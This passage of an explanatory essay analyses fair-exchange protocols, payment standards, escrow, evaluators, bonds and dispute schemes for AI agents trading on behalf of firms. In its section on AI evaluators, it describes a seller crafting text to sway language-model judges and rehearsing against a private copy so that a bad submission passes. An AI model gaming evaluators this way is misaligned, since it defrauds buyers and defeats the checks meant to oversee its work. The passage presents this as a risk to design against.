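The competitor's own server is unsuitable because the competitor could change the program. Both firms might accept a bank, a marketplace or a cloud company as the host. Such a host has a known address and a business to lose, but it may have a reason to favour one side, for example if the competitor is its largest customer or if it supplied the model behind B. The contract could also run on a protected processor that proves which code it is running.

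A blockchain runs a contract on many computers with different owners. In an interview published by Agoric, Miller describes it as a computer built "out of agreement", which can be more trustworthy than any single machine. His interviewer, Brian Fabien Crain, points out that this still leaves a third party, the blockchain itself. Miller thinks most contracts are local and don't need a host the whole world trusts. Running them off the blockchain is faster and more private, which matters to two competitors who may not want customers to see what they pay for data.

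A dishonest host could do more damage than a dishonest trader. It could tell A that the code matches when it doesn't, which would defeat every check. It could also steal deposits, as a dishonest escrow agent could, but from all its customers at once. With 5,000 open contracts of $3,000 each, it would control $15 million. A host could also profit without stealing deposits. For instance, if A deposited the full $4,000 it was willing to pay, the host could tell B that amount.

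Even control over the timing of transactions may be enough to cheat users. The price-reporting service openOracle runs on Arbitrum, a blockchain network whose *sequencer* decides which transactions go through and in what order. Users can dispute a wrong price before it becomes final. According to openOracle's *Other considerations*, a dishonest sequencer could block the dispute, let the wrong price become final and take all the value at stake.

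Even an honest host can shut down. Interlay's *Closing a Chapter* announced that two blockchains, Interlay and Kintsugi, would stop running after 22 July 2026. Users could withdraw bitcoin and other outside assets until then, but they could not move the chains' own tokens elsewhere. An agent with money in a three-month contract would have to watch for such notices and withdraw in time, but it can't withdraw if it has given up its right to leave.

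## Can agents do without a trusted third party?

In 1980 the computer scientists Even and Yacobi showed that two parties on their own can't guarantee a fair exchange. Agents that trade directly avoid the risk that a host steals deposits, favours one side or shuts down, but they can only make cheating unprofitable or reduce how much they need a third party.

### The last message

Suppose agents A and B act for anonymous principals and want to reveal their principals' identities to each other simultaneously. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner use a similar example, in which two strangers exchange digital identity cards. A trusted third party makes such an exchange easy, because it can collect both identities before forwarding either. Without one, the agents must exchange messages directly, and some message must be the first to give one of them enough information to identify the other's principal. If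 B receives that message, it can stop replying, and A never learns who B's principal is.

This is Rabin's version of the argument, as Torabi Dashti and Mauw recount it in *Fair Exchange*. Even and Yacobi reasoned the same way about signing a contract. If message n is what first lets A compute the signed contract, B must have sent it. B learned nothing from its own message, so B became able to compute the contract either earlier or later than A did. Dividing the exchange into more messages doesn't help, because one side can still compute the contract before the other. Agreeing to send at the same instant doesn't help either, because B can send nothing.

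Pagnia and Gärtner proved in 1999 that even honest agents can't guarantee a fair exchange without a trusted third party if an agent may crash and messages may take any length of time. An agent that hears nothing can't tell whether the other has crashed or is only slow, so it doesn't know whether to give up. Their proof shows that a method of fair exchange would also solve distributed consensus, a problem that others had already proved unsolvable under these conditions.

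*Impossibility results on fair exchange* (2010) proves that fair exchange is impossible without an identified participant whom everyone trusts in advance, even when messages arrive within a known time.

### Releasing a secret bit by bit

Even and Yacobi's argument applies when a single message lets a side that knew nothing about the signature compute all of it. Even, Goldreich and Lempel (1985), in *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts*, avoid such a message by releasing secrets one bit at a time. If B stops early, both sides are missing about the same number of bits and can find them by trial and error. Whoever is one bit behind has about twice as much work.

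B could send false bits, so the method includes a hidden check. Each side prepares, say, 40 pairs of secrets, and anyone who holds both secrets of any one pair effectively has the signature. Before the release begins, each side receives one secret from each of the other's pairs, and the sender can't tell which one. To keep A from completing any pair, B would have to falsify a secret in every pair without ever choosing one that A already has. The chance of that is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

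The method assumes both sides have about equal computing power, which puts a less capable agent at a disadvantage. Suppose each side is still missing 60 bits when B stops. If A can test a billion possibilities per second, it needs up to 37 years to finish, while a B that is a thousand times faster needs up to 13 days.

### Trading in instalments

The impossibility results apply to guarantees that must hold however the counterparty behaves, but a self-interested counterparty cheats only if it gains by cheating. Torabi Dashti and Mauw give the example of a taxi passenger who tears a €100 note in half, hands the driver one half and promises the other on arrival. The passenger gains nothing by keeping the second half. A malicious passenger could still keep it, so the driver has to assume that the passenger is rational.

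Sandholm and Lesser (1995) analysed how software agents can trade without enforcement in *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems*. The basic method is to split the goods and the payment into parts and exchange them in stages, so that at each stage both agents gain more by continuing than by disappearing.

Suppose B sends the $2,000 dataset in 400 batches and A pays $5 after each one. Once A has the last batch, it has nothing more to gain by paying. B can foresee this and won't send batch 400. That makes batch 399 the last one, so A has no reason to pay for that either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier batch, so B sends nothing.

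The trade can work if A loses something by cheating, such as future business or the money needed to set up a new identity. If that loss is worth $5, A does at least as well by paying up to $5 for the last batch. B can then safely send that batch, so trade in the earlier batches no longer breaks down.

Earlier instalments can be larger, because an agent that cheats also loses its profit on the rest of the deal. A will pay for batch k if

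pₖ ≤ c + Sₖ

where pₖ is the payment, c the cost of cheating and Sₖ the profit A expects from the batches still to come. Suppose each dollar's worth of data is worth $1.30 to the small firm. The first payment can then be about $465 and the second about $358, falling to $5 or less at the end. This takes 19 payments instead of 400, which matters if each one has a fee. At a card processor's minimum of about $0.30, 400 payments would cost $120.

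B has to estimate how much A would lose by cheating and how much A expects to earn from future trade, and B bears the loss if it guesses wrong. If the roles were reversed and A delivered first, A would face the same problem with B, which may have dozens of identities and lose almost nothing by abandoning one, so the safe size of the last instalment would be close to zero. B's principal also competes with the small firm, so it might accept a small loss in order to cause a larger one. But an agent that stops at the first missed payment or delivery can lose only one instalment, however capable or malicious the other side is.

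### A third party for disputes only

Agents can also involve the third party only if something goes wrong. In *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, Asokan, Shoup and Waidner describe a way to do this for items that consist of a digital signature, such as an electronic cheque or an airline ticket. A could use it to exchange a signed cheque for the competitor's signed licence to the dataset.

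Each agent first sends the other everything except one number that completes its signature. The rest of the exchange has four steps:

1. A encrypts its missing number so that only the third party can read it, sends it to B, and proves that it is the right number.
2. B does the same for A.
3. A sends its number unencrypted.
4. B sends its number unencrypted.

If B doesn't respond at step 2, A asks the third party to cancel. If A sends nothing at step 3, B gives its own number to the third party, which decrypts A's number for B and keeps B's for A. If B sends nothing at step 4, A asks the third party to decrypt the copy it received at step 2. The third party records its decision on each exchange, so A can't cancel and then collect B's signature.

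The proof in steps 1 and 2 works by random spot checks. In each round, the sender encrypts a random number, and the receiver asks it to reveal either how it made that encryption or the sum of the random number and the secret one. Neither answer alone reveals the secret, and a sender that cheated can usually pass only one of the two checks. After 40 rounds, a false encryption gets through about once in a trillion attempts.

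Neither agent needs a deadline, because each can end the exchange at any time by contacting the third party. The third party must be honest and eventually reachable, but it does nothing in most trades, so it is cheaper to run than an escrow agent. It also never holds either side's assets.

Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues prove in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that the agent that waits is still at a disadvantage in every fair method that lets both sides avoid the third party and lets either side end the exchange without the other's help. In their example, a broker offers to sell shares and the buyer commits to the purchase. The buyer could go to the third party at once, but waits to avoid the cost and delay. While the buyer waits, the broker looks for someone who will supply the shares for less. If she finds nobody, she cancels the trade by telling the third party that the buyer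 never responded.

The seller's advantage lasts only as long as the buyer is willing to wait. An AI agent buying for someone can limit the wait to a few seconds, which leaves the seller little time to look for a better deal. But if every agent waits only a few seconds, the third party will have to handle many trades that would have finished without it if the agents had waited longer.

### A swap between two blockchains

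If both assets are on one blockchain, a smart contract can swap them directly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps with HTLCs* (2020) points out that traders usually swap assets on different blockchains through a centralised exchange, which they have to trust and which charges fees. A *hash time-locked contract* removes the need for the exchange. It pays out to whoever supplies a particular secret before a deadline, and otherwise returns the asset to its owner.

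The contract doesn't contain the secret itself, only its *hash*, a short code that is easy to compute from the secret but practically impossible to reverse. Han, Lin and Yu (2019), in *On the optionality and fairness of Atomic Swaps*, describe the standard procedure. Suppose Alice has $1,000 in dollar tokens on one blockchain and wants Bob's coins, also worth $1,000, on another:

1. Alice picks a random secret s and computes its hash h. She locks her tokens in a contract that pays Bob if he supplies s within 48 hours and otherwise lets her take them back.
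2. Bob copies h from the first blockchain. He locks his coins in a contract that pays Alice if she supplies s within 24 hours and otherwise lets him take them back.
3. Alice supplies s to the second contract and receives the coins. This publishes s.
4. Bob reads s on the second blockchain, supplies it to the first contract and receives the tokens.

If Alice never supplies s, Bob takes his coins back after 24 hours and Alice takes her tokens back after 48. Her deadline is later because Bob needs time to use s. If both deadlines were at 24 hours, she could collect the coins in the last minute and then reclaim her own tokens before Bob could act. The standard deadlines give Bob at least a day, but he can lose both assets if he is offline for all of it, so his agent has to keep watching the second blockchain.

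This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the two blockchains act as third parties. They hold the assets and keep time, and Alice can't collect the coins without making s public. Neither blockchain relies on any single machine being honest. Torabi Dashti and Mauw cite a related theorem that a group whose members all have direct, timely connections to each other can carry out fair exchanges if fewer than a third of them are dishonest. Two agents on their own don't meet that condition if either one cheats.

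Alice and Bob still depend on the computers that process the transactions, which on some blockchains belong to *miners*. If Alice paid enough miners to ignore Bob's claim until hour 48, she could take her tokens back and keep his coins. *Rapidash* presents swaps in which a trader and miners working together have no incentive to cheat, provided that they control less than all the mining power and nobody outside the group is paying them to cheat. The paper also reports that two contracts that are each safe in this sense can be unsafe when combined into a swap.

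### The free option

Once Bob has locked his coins, Alice has up to 24 hours to decide whether to complete the swap. Suppose the price of the coins is equally likely to rise or fall by 10% in that time. If it rises, Alice pays $1,000 for coins worth $1,100 and gains $100. If it falls, she lets the swap expire and loses nothing. On average she gains

½ × $100 + ½ × $0 = $50

at Bob's expense. Bob agreed to exchange his coins for $1,000. If the price rises, he gets $1,000, and if it falls, he keeps coins worth $900, so he ends up with $950 on average.

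Han and colleagues show that the swap is equivalent to a free call option for Alice. Using a standard pricing model, they estimate that the option is worth about 2% to 3% of the asset's value for cryptocurrencies, or $20 to $30 on a $1,000 swap, and about 0.3% for shares and ordinary currencies. The example gives a higher figure because a 10% move in one day is large.

The option is worth more to a faster agent or a better forecaster. Alice earns the full $50 only if she sees the price move before she has to decide. A slower agent might have to decide earlier to be sure that its transaction goes through in time. If it decides before the price moves and predicts the direction correctly with probability q, it completes the swap only when it predicts a rise, and gains on average

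½ × [q × $100 − (1 − q) × $100] = $50 × (2q − 1)

The agent's average gain is zero if it guesses at random, $20 if it is right 70% of the time, and $50 if it is always right. An agent that forecasts well can also choose which swaps to start. If it starts them only when the chance of a rise is 60%, and still sees the move before deciding, its average gain is $60.

A faster blockchain doesn't solve this because, as a speaker at the Scaling Bitcoin workshop (2018) pointed out, whoever holds the secret can always reveal it late.

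Bob can also let Alice down by declining to lock his coins after she locks her tokens, which then stay locked until hour 48. *Failure is (literally) an Option* (2021) calls this a sore loser attack and notes that nothing is stolen, but one side's money is tied up while the other side can use its own freely.

### Charging for the option

A *premium* makes Alice pay for the right to wait. Han and colleagues propose two versions. When the aim is simply to exchange currencies, Alice deposits a premium that she gets back if she completes the swap and that otherwise goes to Bob. When the two sides actually want an option, Bob keeps the premium whatever Alice does. In the 10% example, Alice's gains would be:

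| Premium | Price rises | Price falls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| $50, returned on completion | $100 | −$50 | $25 |
| $100, returned on completion | $100 | −$100 | $0 |
| $50, never returned | $50 | −$50 | $0 |

An honest trader gets a returnable premium back, but the premium has to be larger. If it is $50, Alice still does better by walking away when the price falls, because she loses $50 instead of the $100 she would lose by completing the swap. A premium that covers the largest likely fall removes that incentive.

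The premium needs protection too. *Failure is (literally) an Option* suggests that a premium of 2% is often appropriate, but explains that adding one places one exchange inside another. Whoever deposits the premium first can have that money tied up while the other side does nothing. A second, smaller premium can protect the first. At 2%, a $1,000 swap requires a $20 premium, and protecting that $20 requires a premium of only $0.40, which most traders would be willing to risk.

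Han and colleagues' versions work directly on blockchains with full smart contracts, such as Ethereum, but Bitcoin would need one new instruction to support them. In *Towards faster settlement in HTLC-based Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps* (2022), Mazumdar has both sides deposit a premium. A party can cancel a deal it no longer wants, but if it stalls instead, it pays the other. *Transferable Cross-Chain Options* (2022) mentions a proposal by Robinson to split each swap into a sequence of very small ones, so that less is at stake at any one time.

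An agent that forecasts worse than its counterparty can also avoid most of the problem by swapping assets whose relative price hardly moves, such as two tokens pegged to the dollar. Otherwise it should insist on a premium or offer to pick the secret. If it picks the secret, it has to lock its assets first, but the counterparty no longer gets a day to watch the price after both sides have committed.

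### Buying data that a program can check

The secret in a hash time-locked contract can also be the key to an encrypted file. Suppose the small firm needs a route that visits 200 addresses in under 900 kilometres. Such a route may be hard to find, but a program can check it in moments. B has one and wants $50 for it, but neither agent wants to send the route or the payment first.

*Zero-knowledge contingent payment* solves this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. B encrypts the route and sends A the encrypted file, the hash of the key, and a proof that the key with this hash decrypts the file to a valid route. A then locks $50 in a contract that pays whoever supplies the key. B has to publish the key to collect the money, and A uses the key to read the file. Others can see the key on the blockchain but don't have the file.

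Such proofs can take a lot of computation for a large file. FairSwap, a protocol for selling digital goods, replaces the proof with a right to complain. B commits to an encrypted record of each step of the checking program, A locks the payment, and B reveals the key. A then decrypts the file, and if it finds an error, it sends the contract the step that went wrong. The contract recomputes only that step and refunds A if the complaint is correct. If A doesn't complain before the deadline, B gets the money.

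Eckey, Faust and Schlosser (2019) developed a related protocol, OptiSwap, in which the agents hardly need the smart contract unless they disagree. It also guards against a counterparty that tries to make the honest side pay fees. This protection matters to a small firm because a rival with more money could otherwise make every trade expensive.

Some blockchains, including Bitcoin, can't run contracts as complex as these. An *adaptor signature* can tie a payment to a secret without one. As *A402* (2026) explains, the buyer gives the seller an unfinished signature on the payment, which the seller can complete only with the secret. In a common version, the unfinished signature contains a number ŝ, and the finished one contains

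s = ŝ + t

where t is the secret. To collect the payment, the seller has to publish s. The buyer already knows ŝ and calculates t = s − ŝ. To the blockchain this is an ordinary payment.

*How To Make Delegated Payments on Bitcoin* (Taylor, Gerhart and Thyagarajan, 2026) adapts this for a buyer who leaves the purchase to proxies, such as AI agents. The ordinary version would show the proxies the secret. In the adapted version, the buyer puts money in a wallet that the proxies control jointly, for example one where any two of three can pay. The seller advertises the secret, t, with a proof that it knows t. The proxies then generate a random number r in shares, so that none of them knows the whole number, and encrypt the shares for the seller. They give the seller an unfinished signature that it can complete only with t + r.

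The seller works out r, completes the signature and collects the money. The proxies can now calculate t + r, but they learn nothing about t from the sum. They send the sum to the buyer with their shares of r, and the buyer subtracts r to get the secret.

Taylor and colleagues prove three properties under standard cryptographic assumptions. If the proxies' output passes its checks, a seller with the secret can turn it into a valid payment. If the seller collects the payment, the buyer can recover the secret. The proxies also learn nothing about the secret, as long as there are fewer dishonest proxies than the number needed to pay. The second property also requires enough honest proxies to give the buyer their shares, so in a group of three, at most one can be dishonest.

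They tested the method on Bitcoin's test network. With three proxies, they estimate that the computing for a million purchases would cost $9 to $12. Nearly all the expense is therefore the normal transaction fee, which was about $1.80 per purchase when they wrote.

The small firm could use three agents in this way, and B would gain little by manipulating only one of them. But any two could spend the money in the wallet, so the agents, like code reviewers, should run on different models.

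The proofs guarantee only that the buyer gets the secret the seller advertised, not that it is worth having. In Taylor and colleagues' example, someone sells the private key to a wallet, then empties the wallet before the buyer can use the key. The exchange is fair, but the key is worthless. They suggest locking the funds so the seller can't move them until the sale is complete. For the delivery records, the secret could be a key to a file stored elsewhere. A program could check that the key opens the file and that every row has a date, but it couldn't verify from the file alone that the deliveries really took that long.

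## Who decides whether a service was delivered?

The trade between A and B also includes three months of corrections and updates for $1,000. An atomic exchange can't cover this work, so somebody has to judge whether B has done it, and the main payment protocols for agents don't provide a judge.

### What payment protocols check

x402 is an open protocol that lets a program pay for something in the same exchange of messages in which it asks for it. If B sold monthly updates this way, a sale would have five steps:

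1. A asks B's server for the file.
2. The server replies with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", along with its price and the address to pay.
3. A repeats the request with a signed authorisation to transfer that amount to that address.
4. The server, or a payment service known as a *facilitator*, checks the authorisation and collects the money.
5. The server sends the file.

Under the x402 specification, the facilitator checks A's signature and balance, the amount, the recipient and the time limit, then simulates the transfer to make sure it will go through. These checks cover only the payment, so it still succeeds if the server sends an empty file.

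Coinbase, where x402 began, has processed more than 100 million transactions through its facilitator. It warns that payments of the two main types are irreversible, so buyers have to be careful whom they pay. Its catalogue of sellers offers little guidance, because a listing shows only that a service has received a payment, not that its answers are correct. The spending limits Coinbase recommends are reasonable protection for purchases of a cent or less, where A can stop buying after one bad answer, but poor protection for a $1,000 job.

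The payments company Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched a similar system, the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), on 18 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Why Stripe’s Machine Payments Protocol Signals A Turning Point For Micropayments*. *The "Payment" HTTP Authentication Scheme* (Ryan, Moxey and colleagues, 2026) describes its core, which lets a server demand payment before granting access, by any method both sides support. Mao and colleagues consider MPP the most mature of the agent payment protocols they examined. It can tie a payment to the exact contents of A's request, so nobody can reuse the payment for a different request, but it doesn't check the answer. MPP's makers list disputes among the features they can introduce gradually. AP2, a protocol for signed spending limits, doesn't cover delivery either, but a draft on the IETF's site proposes adding delivery checks and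 escrow around it.

Some sellers issue receipts. x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* describes an optional extension in which the seller's server signs its price before payment and a receipt afterwards. The receipt records only the web address A requested, A's wallet, the network and the time. The documentation presents it as proof of delivery, but B could issue a valid receipt for a file of invented records. The receipt would still help the small firm if B later denied having dealt with A.

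A newer type of x402 payment allows refunds. *Add authCapture scheme specification* (A1igator, 2026) proposed holding the buyer's money and settling the payment later, and the project accepted the specification on 13 May. According to *Scheme*, a facilitator or a smart contract can have the power to release the money or return it, but somebody still has to decide which to do.

### A job under ERC-8183

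Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard smart contract that does include a judge. They published it on 25 February 2026, and in late November it was still a draft. Each job has a *client* who pays, a *provider* who does the work, and an *evaluator* who decides whether the work meets the terms. The job for the updates would pass through four stages:

- **Open.** A creates the job with a description, a deadline and the evaluator's address. A and B agree on a price.
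- **Funded.** A pays $1,000 into the contract and can't withdraw it alone before the deadline.
- **Submitted.** B sends the contract a reference to the finished work, such as the hash of a file.
- **Closed.** If the evaluator approves, the contract pays B. If the evaluator rejects the work, the contract refunds A. After the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to A if the evaluator hasn't ruled.

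The contract stores only a reference to the work, so the evaluator has to obtain the work itself from B. B gets paid if the evaluator approves the work, even if A never received the file.

The refund rule favours the client. B could deliver perfect updates and go unpaid because the evaluator crashed, while A kept a copy of them. B could not appeal, because the standard treats every rejection and expiry as final. A provider should therefore refuse a job if the deadline leaves little time for review.

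The client can also attach a *hook*, a program that runs before and after most steps and can block them. If A were the provider and B the client, B could attach a hook that let A submit its work but blocked the approval, and B could then collect a refund after the deadline. Crapis and colleagues advise clients to audit hooks, but in this case the provider needs to audit them. Their sample program accepts only hooks that an administrator has approved.

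Under the standard, the client states the price it expects when it pays, and the payment fails if the price has changed. The sample program leaves out this check and lets the provider set the price. Suppose A agrees to $1,000 but has allowed the contract to draw up to $4,000. B could raise the price to $4,000 just before A's payment goes through, and the contract would take all of it. A would get the money back only if the evaluator rejected the job or the deadline passed. An agent good at finding software flaws would notice the missing check. A can protect itself by allowing the contract to draw exactly $1,000.

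In early 2026, Mao and colleagues found this kind of contract in use on the Virtuals platform, but not as a general standard.

### Looking up the judge's reputation

A malicious evaluator can approve or reject whatever it likes. For high-value jobs, Crapis and colleagues therefore suggest relying on deposits or reputation, and for reputation they point to *ERC-8004*, an Ethereum proposal by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025). It sets up three public registries, which hold agents' identities, their clients' feedback and the results of checks on their work. Mao and colleagues mistakenly describe ERC-8004 as a standard that limits what agents can spend, but it contains no spending limits and does not cover payments.

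A stronger agent could fill these registries with favourable entries. According to the standard, someone with many identities can inflate an agent's reputation. In one published version, an agent must sign an authorisation before a client can rate it, so B could authorise its own fake clients and withhold permission from A. The agent under review also chooses who checks its work. A should therefore ignore average scores and count only feedback and checks from parties it already has reason to trust.

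### The buyer as judge

ERC-8183 allows the client to name itself as evaluator. This costs nothing, and the small firm knows best what it needs. But a client that judges the work can reject it, keep a copy and take its money back. If A were selling to B on these terms, B wouldn't have to invent a fault, because it could wait for the deadline and then claim a refund. Monthly instalments would limit A's loss to one month's work.

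When A is the buyer, the risk is that B fools it into approving a service that wasn't delivered. A's approval is as final as any other evaluator's, so B has to deceive A only once per payment.

### A mediator with the third key

In the *ERC-8183* discussion thread, a commenter asked why the client can't release the money itself, which would be faster and more private when nobody disputes the work. A wallet with three keys makes this possible. A, B and a human mediator each hold one key, and moving the money takes any two, so the mediator can't take it alone as an ordinary escrow agent could. If A is satisfied, A and B sign the payment without involving the mediator. If they disagree, the mediator looks at the evidence and signs with one of them.

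But the mediator and B could together take all of it, so A shouldn't accept a mediator that B suggests. B could also show an honest mediator forged records. A human mediator won't obey instructions hidden in a file and can phone a few customers to ask when their parcels came, but this takes time and money.

B can use that cost to outlast A. Suppose B has done nothing, mediation costs each side $150, and A has a 90% chance of winning its $1,000 back. Going to the mediator is worth

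0.9 × $1,000 − $150 = $750

to A on average. If B offers to refund $760, A does better to accept, and B keeps $240 for no work. B would itself lose $50 on average by going to the mediator, so its threat works only if A believes B is willing to take that loss. A competitor with hundreds of such contracts may be willing, because a reputation for fighting every claim saves it money on the others. If the loser has to pay both fees, mediation is worth $870 to A and B has to offer more.

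### An AI evaluator

A human mediator is too expensive for a job worth a few dollars. Virtuals uses AI agents as evaluators instead. An AI evaluator can read the whole file in seconds, but B can tailor the file to that evaluator. Experimenters have found that language-model judges tend to favour longer answers, and that text written to sway the judge can win high marks for poor work. B could also practise on the evaluator beforehand, as Schefold did on a model when disguising the contracts.

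Practice can make even a good evaluator unreliable. Suppose it wrongly approves 2% of bad submissions. If B can run a copy of it in private, B can make 100 different bad versions and submit one that passes. If the evaluator's mistakes on the different versions are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A can make this harder by using an evaluator that picks its model at random from several families after B has submitted. ERC-8183 permits this, since the evaluator's address can belong to a program that collects opinions from elsewhere.

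Whoever runs the evaluator may also take a bribe. In the sample program for ERC-8183, the evaluator can earn a percentage fee, but only when it approves. At 5%, it would earn $50 for approving the updates, so it has a reason to approve them even if B offers no bribe. A flat fee for either verdict would remove this bias.

Mao and colleagues describe other ways to corrupt the evaluation. One party might secretly run both the provider and the evaluator, register many evaluators to improve the odds that a platform picks one of them, or slip its own evaluator into a job during assignment. They recommend random committees. If B's principal controls 20% of the evaluators, a single randomly chosen evaluator is corrupt 20% of the time, but a majority of a five-member committee is corrupt only about 6% of the time. If it controls 60%, using a committee raises the risk from 60% to 68%. A committee therefore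 protects A only if registering new evaluators is expensive.

### Token holders and arbitrators

Some blockchain systems have people who hold a particular token vote on disputes. Voters deposit money, and those in the minority lose some of it to the majority. This is supposed to make voters look for the truth, on the theory that each expects the others to vote for it. But it also rewards them for guessing what the others will find convincing, so forged evidence that looks genuine at a glance may win.

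B can even corrupt such a vote without paying anyone. Suppose each juror gains $10 by voting with the majority and loses $10 by voting against it. B promises $21 to every juror who votes for B, payable only if B loses. A juror's result is then:

| Vote | If B wins | If A wins |
|---|---|---|
| For A | −$10 | +$10 |
| For B, without the promise | +$10 | −$10 |
| For B, with the promise | +$10 | +$11 |

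With the promise in place, a juror earns more by voting for B whatever the others do. If all the jurors reason this way, B wins and owes nothing. B has to make the promise believable, for instance by locking the money in a smart contract. With 21 jurors, B can lose only if ten or fewer vote for it, so locking up $210 is enough. Blockchain researchers call this a P + epsilon attack. Jurors may resist it if they care about honesty or fear that a corrupt vote will make their tokens worthless. The losing side might also be able to appeal to a larger jury, which would require B to lock up more money.

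A professional arbitrator is harder to bribe with $210, can question both sides and may order B to produce its original records. Courts will usually enforce the ruling. But an arbitrator who wants repeat business has a reason to please a large competitor, which may appoint arbitrators often, rather than the small firm, which may need one once in ten years. Arbitration can also cost more than the job. A should agree in advance on who appoints the arbitrator, how long a case may take and who pays if A loses.

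### How large a bond deters cheating?

If the judge misses some cheating, a bond can still make cheating unprofitable. Suppose B can save $100 by inventing a month's updates. Let g be this gain, p the probability that someone catches B, and D the bond. If nobody catches B, it gains g. Otherwise it gains nothing and loses the bond. On average, cheating earns

(1 − p)g − pD

which is negative when

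D > g(1 − p)/p

For a gain of $100, the bond must exceed $100 if p is 0.5 and $900 if p is 0.1. Better forgeries lower p, and the small firm may not notice. If it assumes that p is 0.5 and asks for a $100 bond when B's forgeries have reduced p to 0.1, B earns 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $100 = $80 on average each time it cheats. The same formula applies to an evaluator's bond, where g is the bribe.

The formula assumes that the judge never punishes an honest seller. If it does so with probability f, honest work also costs fD on average, and the condition becomes

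D > g(1 − p)/(p − f)

If the judge punishes 10% of forgeries (p = 0.1) and 2% of genuine work (f = 0.02), the bond must exceed $1,125 to deter forgery, and an honest seller loses an average of about $22.50 per job to mistaken verdicts. The required bond grows as p approaches f, and no bond is large enough if the judge punishes forgeries no more often than genuine work.

Large bonds also favour large companies. The competitor can easily lock up $1,125 to sell a $333 instalment, but the small firm might have to turn down work if customers asked it for the same bond.

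### When both sides deposit

Two agents can try to do without a judge by making disagreement expensive for both. Suppose A pays $2,000 into a contract, $1,000 for the updates and $1,000 as a deposit, and B adds a deposit of $1,000. The contract pays out only when both sign the same division of the $3,000.

If B does the work, A and B sign a division that gives B $2,000 and returns A's deposit. A gains nothing by refusing to sign, since it would lose the deposit. If B does no work, the fair division returns $2,000 to A and $1,000 to B. B would lose its own deposit by refusing, so neither seems to have a reason to cheat.

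But B can deliver nothing, then hand its key to a program that will sign only one division, with $2,900 for B and $100 for A. Once B proves this to A, arguing is pointless because B can no longer change its mind. A can accept $100 or lose everything. If A cares only about money, it accepts, and B makes a profit of $1,900.

B loses its $1,000 deposit whenever A refuses, so the trick pays on average if A gives in more than about 34% of the time (1,000/2,900 ≈ 0.34). A could extort B in the same way after receiving the updates. The advantage goes to whichever agent first makes an irreversible commitment and proves it to the other. If both commit to incompatible divisions, both lose everything.

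Larger deposits give the extorter more to take. A contract that allows only full payment or a full refund limits the loss, because B could still demand $1,000 for no work but couldn't take A's deposit. A deadline would end the stalemate, but the contract has to pay one side when the deadline passes, and that side can win by waiting, as the client can under ERC-8183.

### Paying first and challenging later

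A seller may not want to wait for a judge after every delivery. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026) proposes paying the seller on delivery and then allowing time for complaints. A would choose a seller by second-price auction, and both sides would sign a contract. A would then lock up the price, and B would post a bond. *PACT* is one person's draft, dated 27 July 2026, and the Internet Engineering Task Force has not adopted it as a standard.

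For a fixed period afterwards, anyone can submit evidence of fraud, along with a stake that they lose if the challenge fails. If the challenge succeeds, a neutral payment service takes back whatever B hasn't yet spent and confiscates the bond. It uses the bond to repay the challenger's costs and pay a small reward, then sends the rest to a neutral recipient so that neither side can profit much from a staged dispute.

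The reward is necessary because checking costs money and usually finds nothing. Suppose a check costs $5, the reward is $90 and B cheats on a fraction x of its jobs. An outsider profits from checking only if

90x > 5(1 − x)

or x is above about 5.3%. If B cheats less often than that, outsiders have no financial reason to look, and A has to do its own checking.

A also may not recover its payment if B spends the money before the challenge succeeds. Under the draft, the service then has nothing to take back, and most of the bond goes to neither A nor B. A buyer should ask for terms that compensate it from the bond first.

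The length of the challenge period determines how large the bond has to be, because only cheating that comes to light in time counts towards p. Invented delivery times may take weeks to show up as bad routes. If A has a 2% chance of noticing them each day, the bond needed to deter a $100 gain is:

| Challenge period | Chance of detection | Minimum bond |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 13% | $658 |
| 30 days | 45% | $120 |
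| 90 days | 84% | $19 |

If B's forgeries are good enough to cut the daily chance of detection to 0.5%, the bond for a 90-day challenge period rises from $19 to about $175. A long challenge period costs an honest seller less under PACT than under ordinary escrow, because only the bond stays locked up.

Sharma lists four ways to establish fraud. Someone can rerun the job and compare the results, inspect a certificate from a trusted execution environment, check a zero-knowledge proof that a particular model produced the output, or ask a jury. Zero-knowledge proofs are practical only for models of up to about a billion parameters, which are small by current standards. All these methods except the jury establish how B's computer produced a file, but they can't show that a van took 40 minutes to reach a customer.

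### When the test and the prose disagree

A contract can be part code and part prose. The code holds the money, enforces the deadline and runs the tests a program can carry out. The prose covers everything else, such as a promise that the records describe real deliveries, and names who will settle disputes about those terms. Reid and colleagues note that errors in software surface quickly and programs can check them, while legal work needs a qualified person's assessment. A contract for software can therefore put more of its terms into code than one for legal work.

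The prose description and the test may conflict. Suppose the description specifies genuine records, but the test checks only that every row has a date, an address and a delivery time between one minute and ten hours. B could generate thousands of invented rows that pass. Under PACT the test takes precedence, because payment depends on it and sellers are supposed to base their prices on it, so B would have fulfilled the contract.

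If the prose takes precedence, B can't win by exploiting gaps in the test, but it can argue about what the words mean, and it may argue better than A. The small firm can reduce both risks by treating the test as a minimum. There is no payment for a file that fails, and a file that passes starts a challenge period in which A can complain to a named person that the records are false. Honest sellers are then less certain of being paid, so they may charge more.

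### Taking the dispute to court

If the evaluator approves forged updates, the small firm can still sue, and signed hashes help it prove what the two sides agreed. Under PACT, both sides sign a hash of the job description and another of the acceptance test, and each keeps the full text. If the competitor later produces a different version, the small firm can use its own copy to show which text matches the signed hash, without the competitor's cooperation.

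However, a signature shows only which key was used, and B could have created that key the same morning. The agreement's prose should therefore name the competitor as a party, state which country's law applies and choose a court or arbitrator. The small firm should also use contact details it found independently to confirm with the competitor that the key belongs to B and that B is authorized to make the agreement.

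### Insuring the job

Someone else can also bear the loss for a fee. *Quantifying Trust* proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, which treats jobs differently depending on what the buyer risks. For the updates, A risks only the $1,000 fee, so it stays in escrow until an evaluator approves the work. An agent that exchanges currency needs the client's money before anyone can judge the result, and withholding its fee does little to help if it loses that money. An *underwriter*, acting as an insurer, therefore charges a premium and promises to compensate the client for specified failures. It can also require the agent's owner to deposit collateral.

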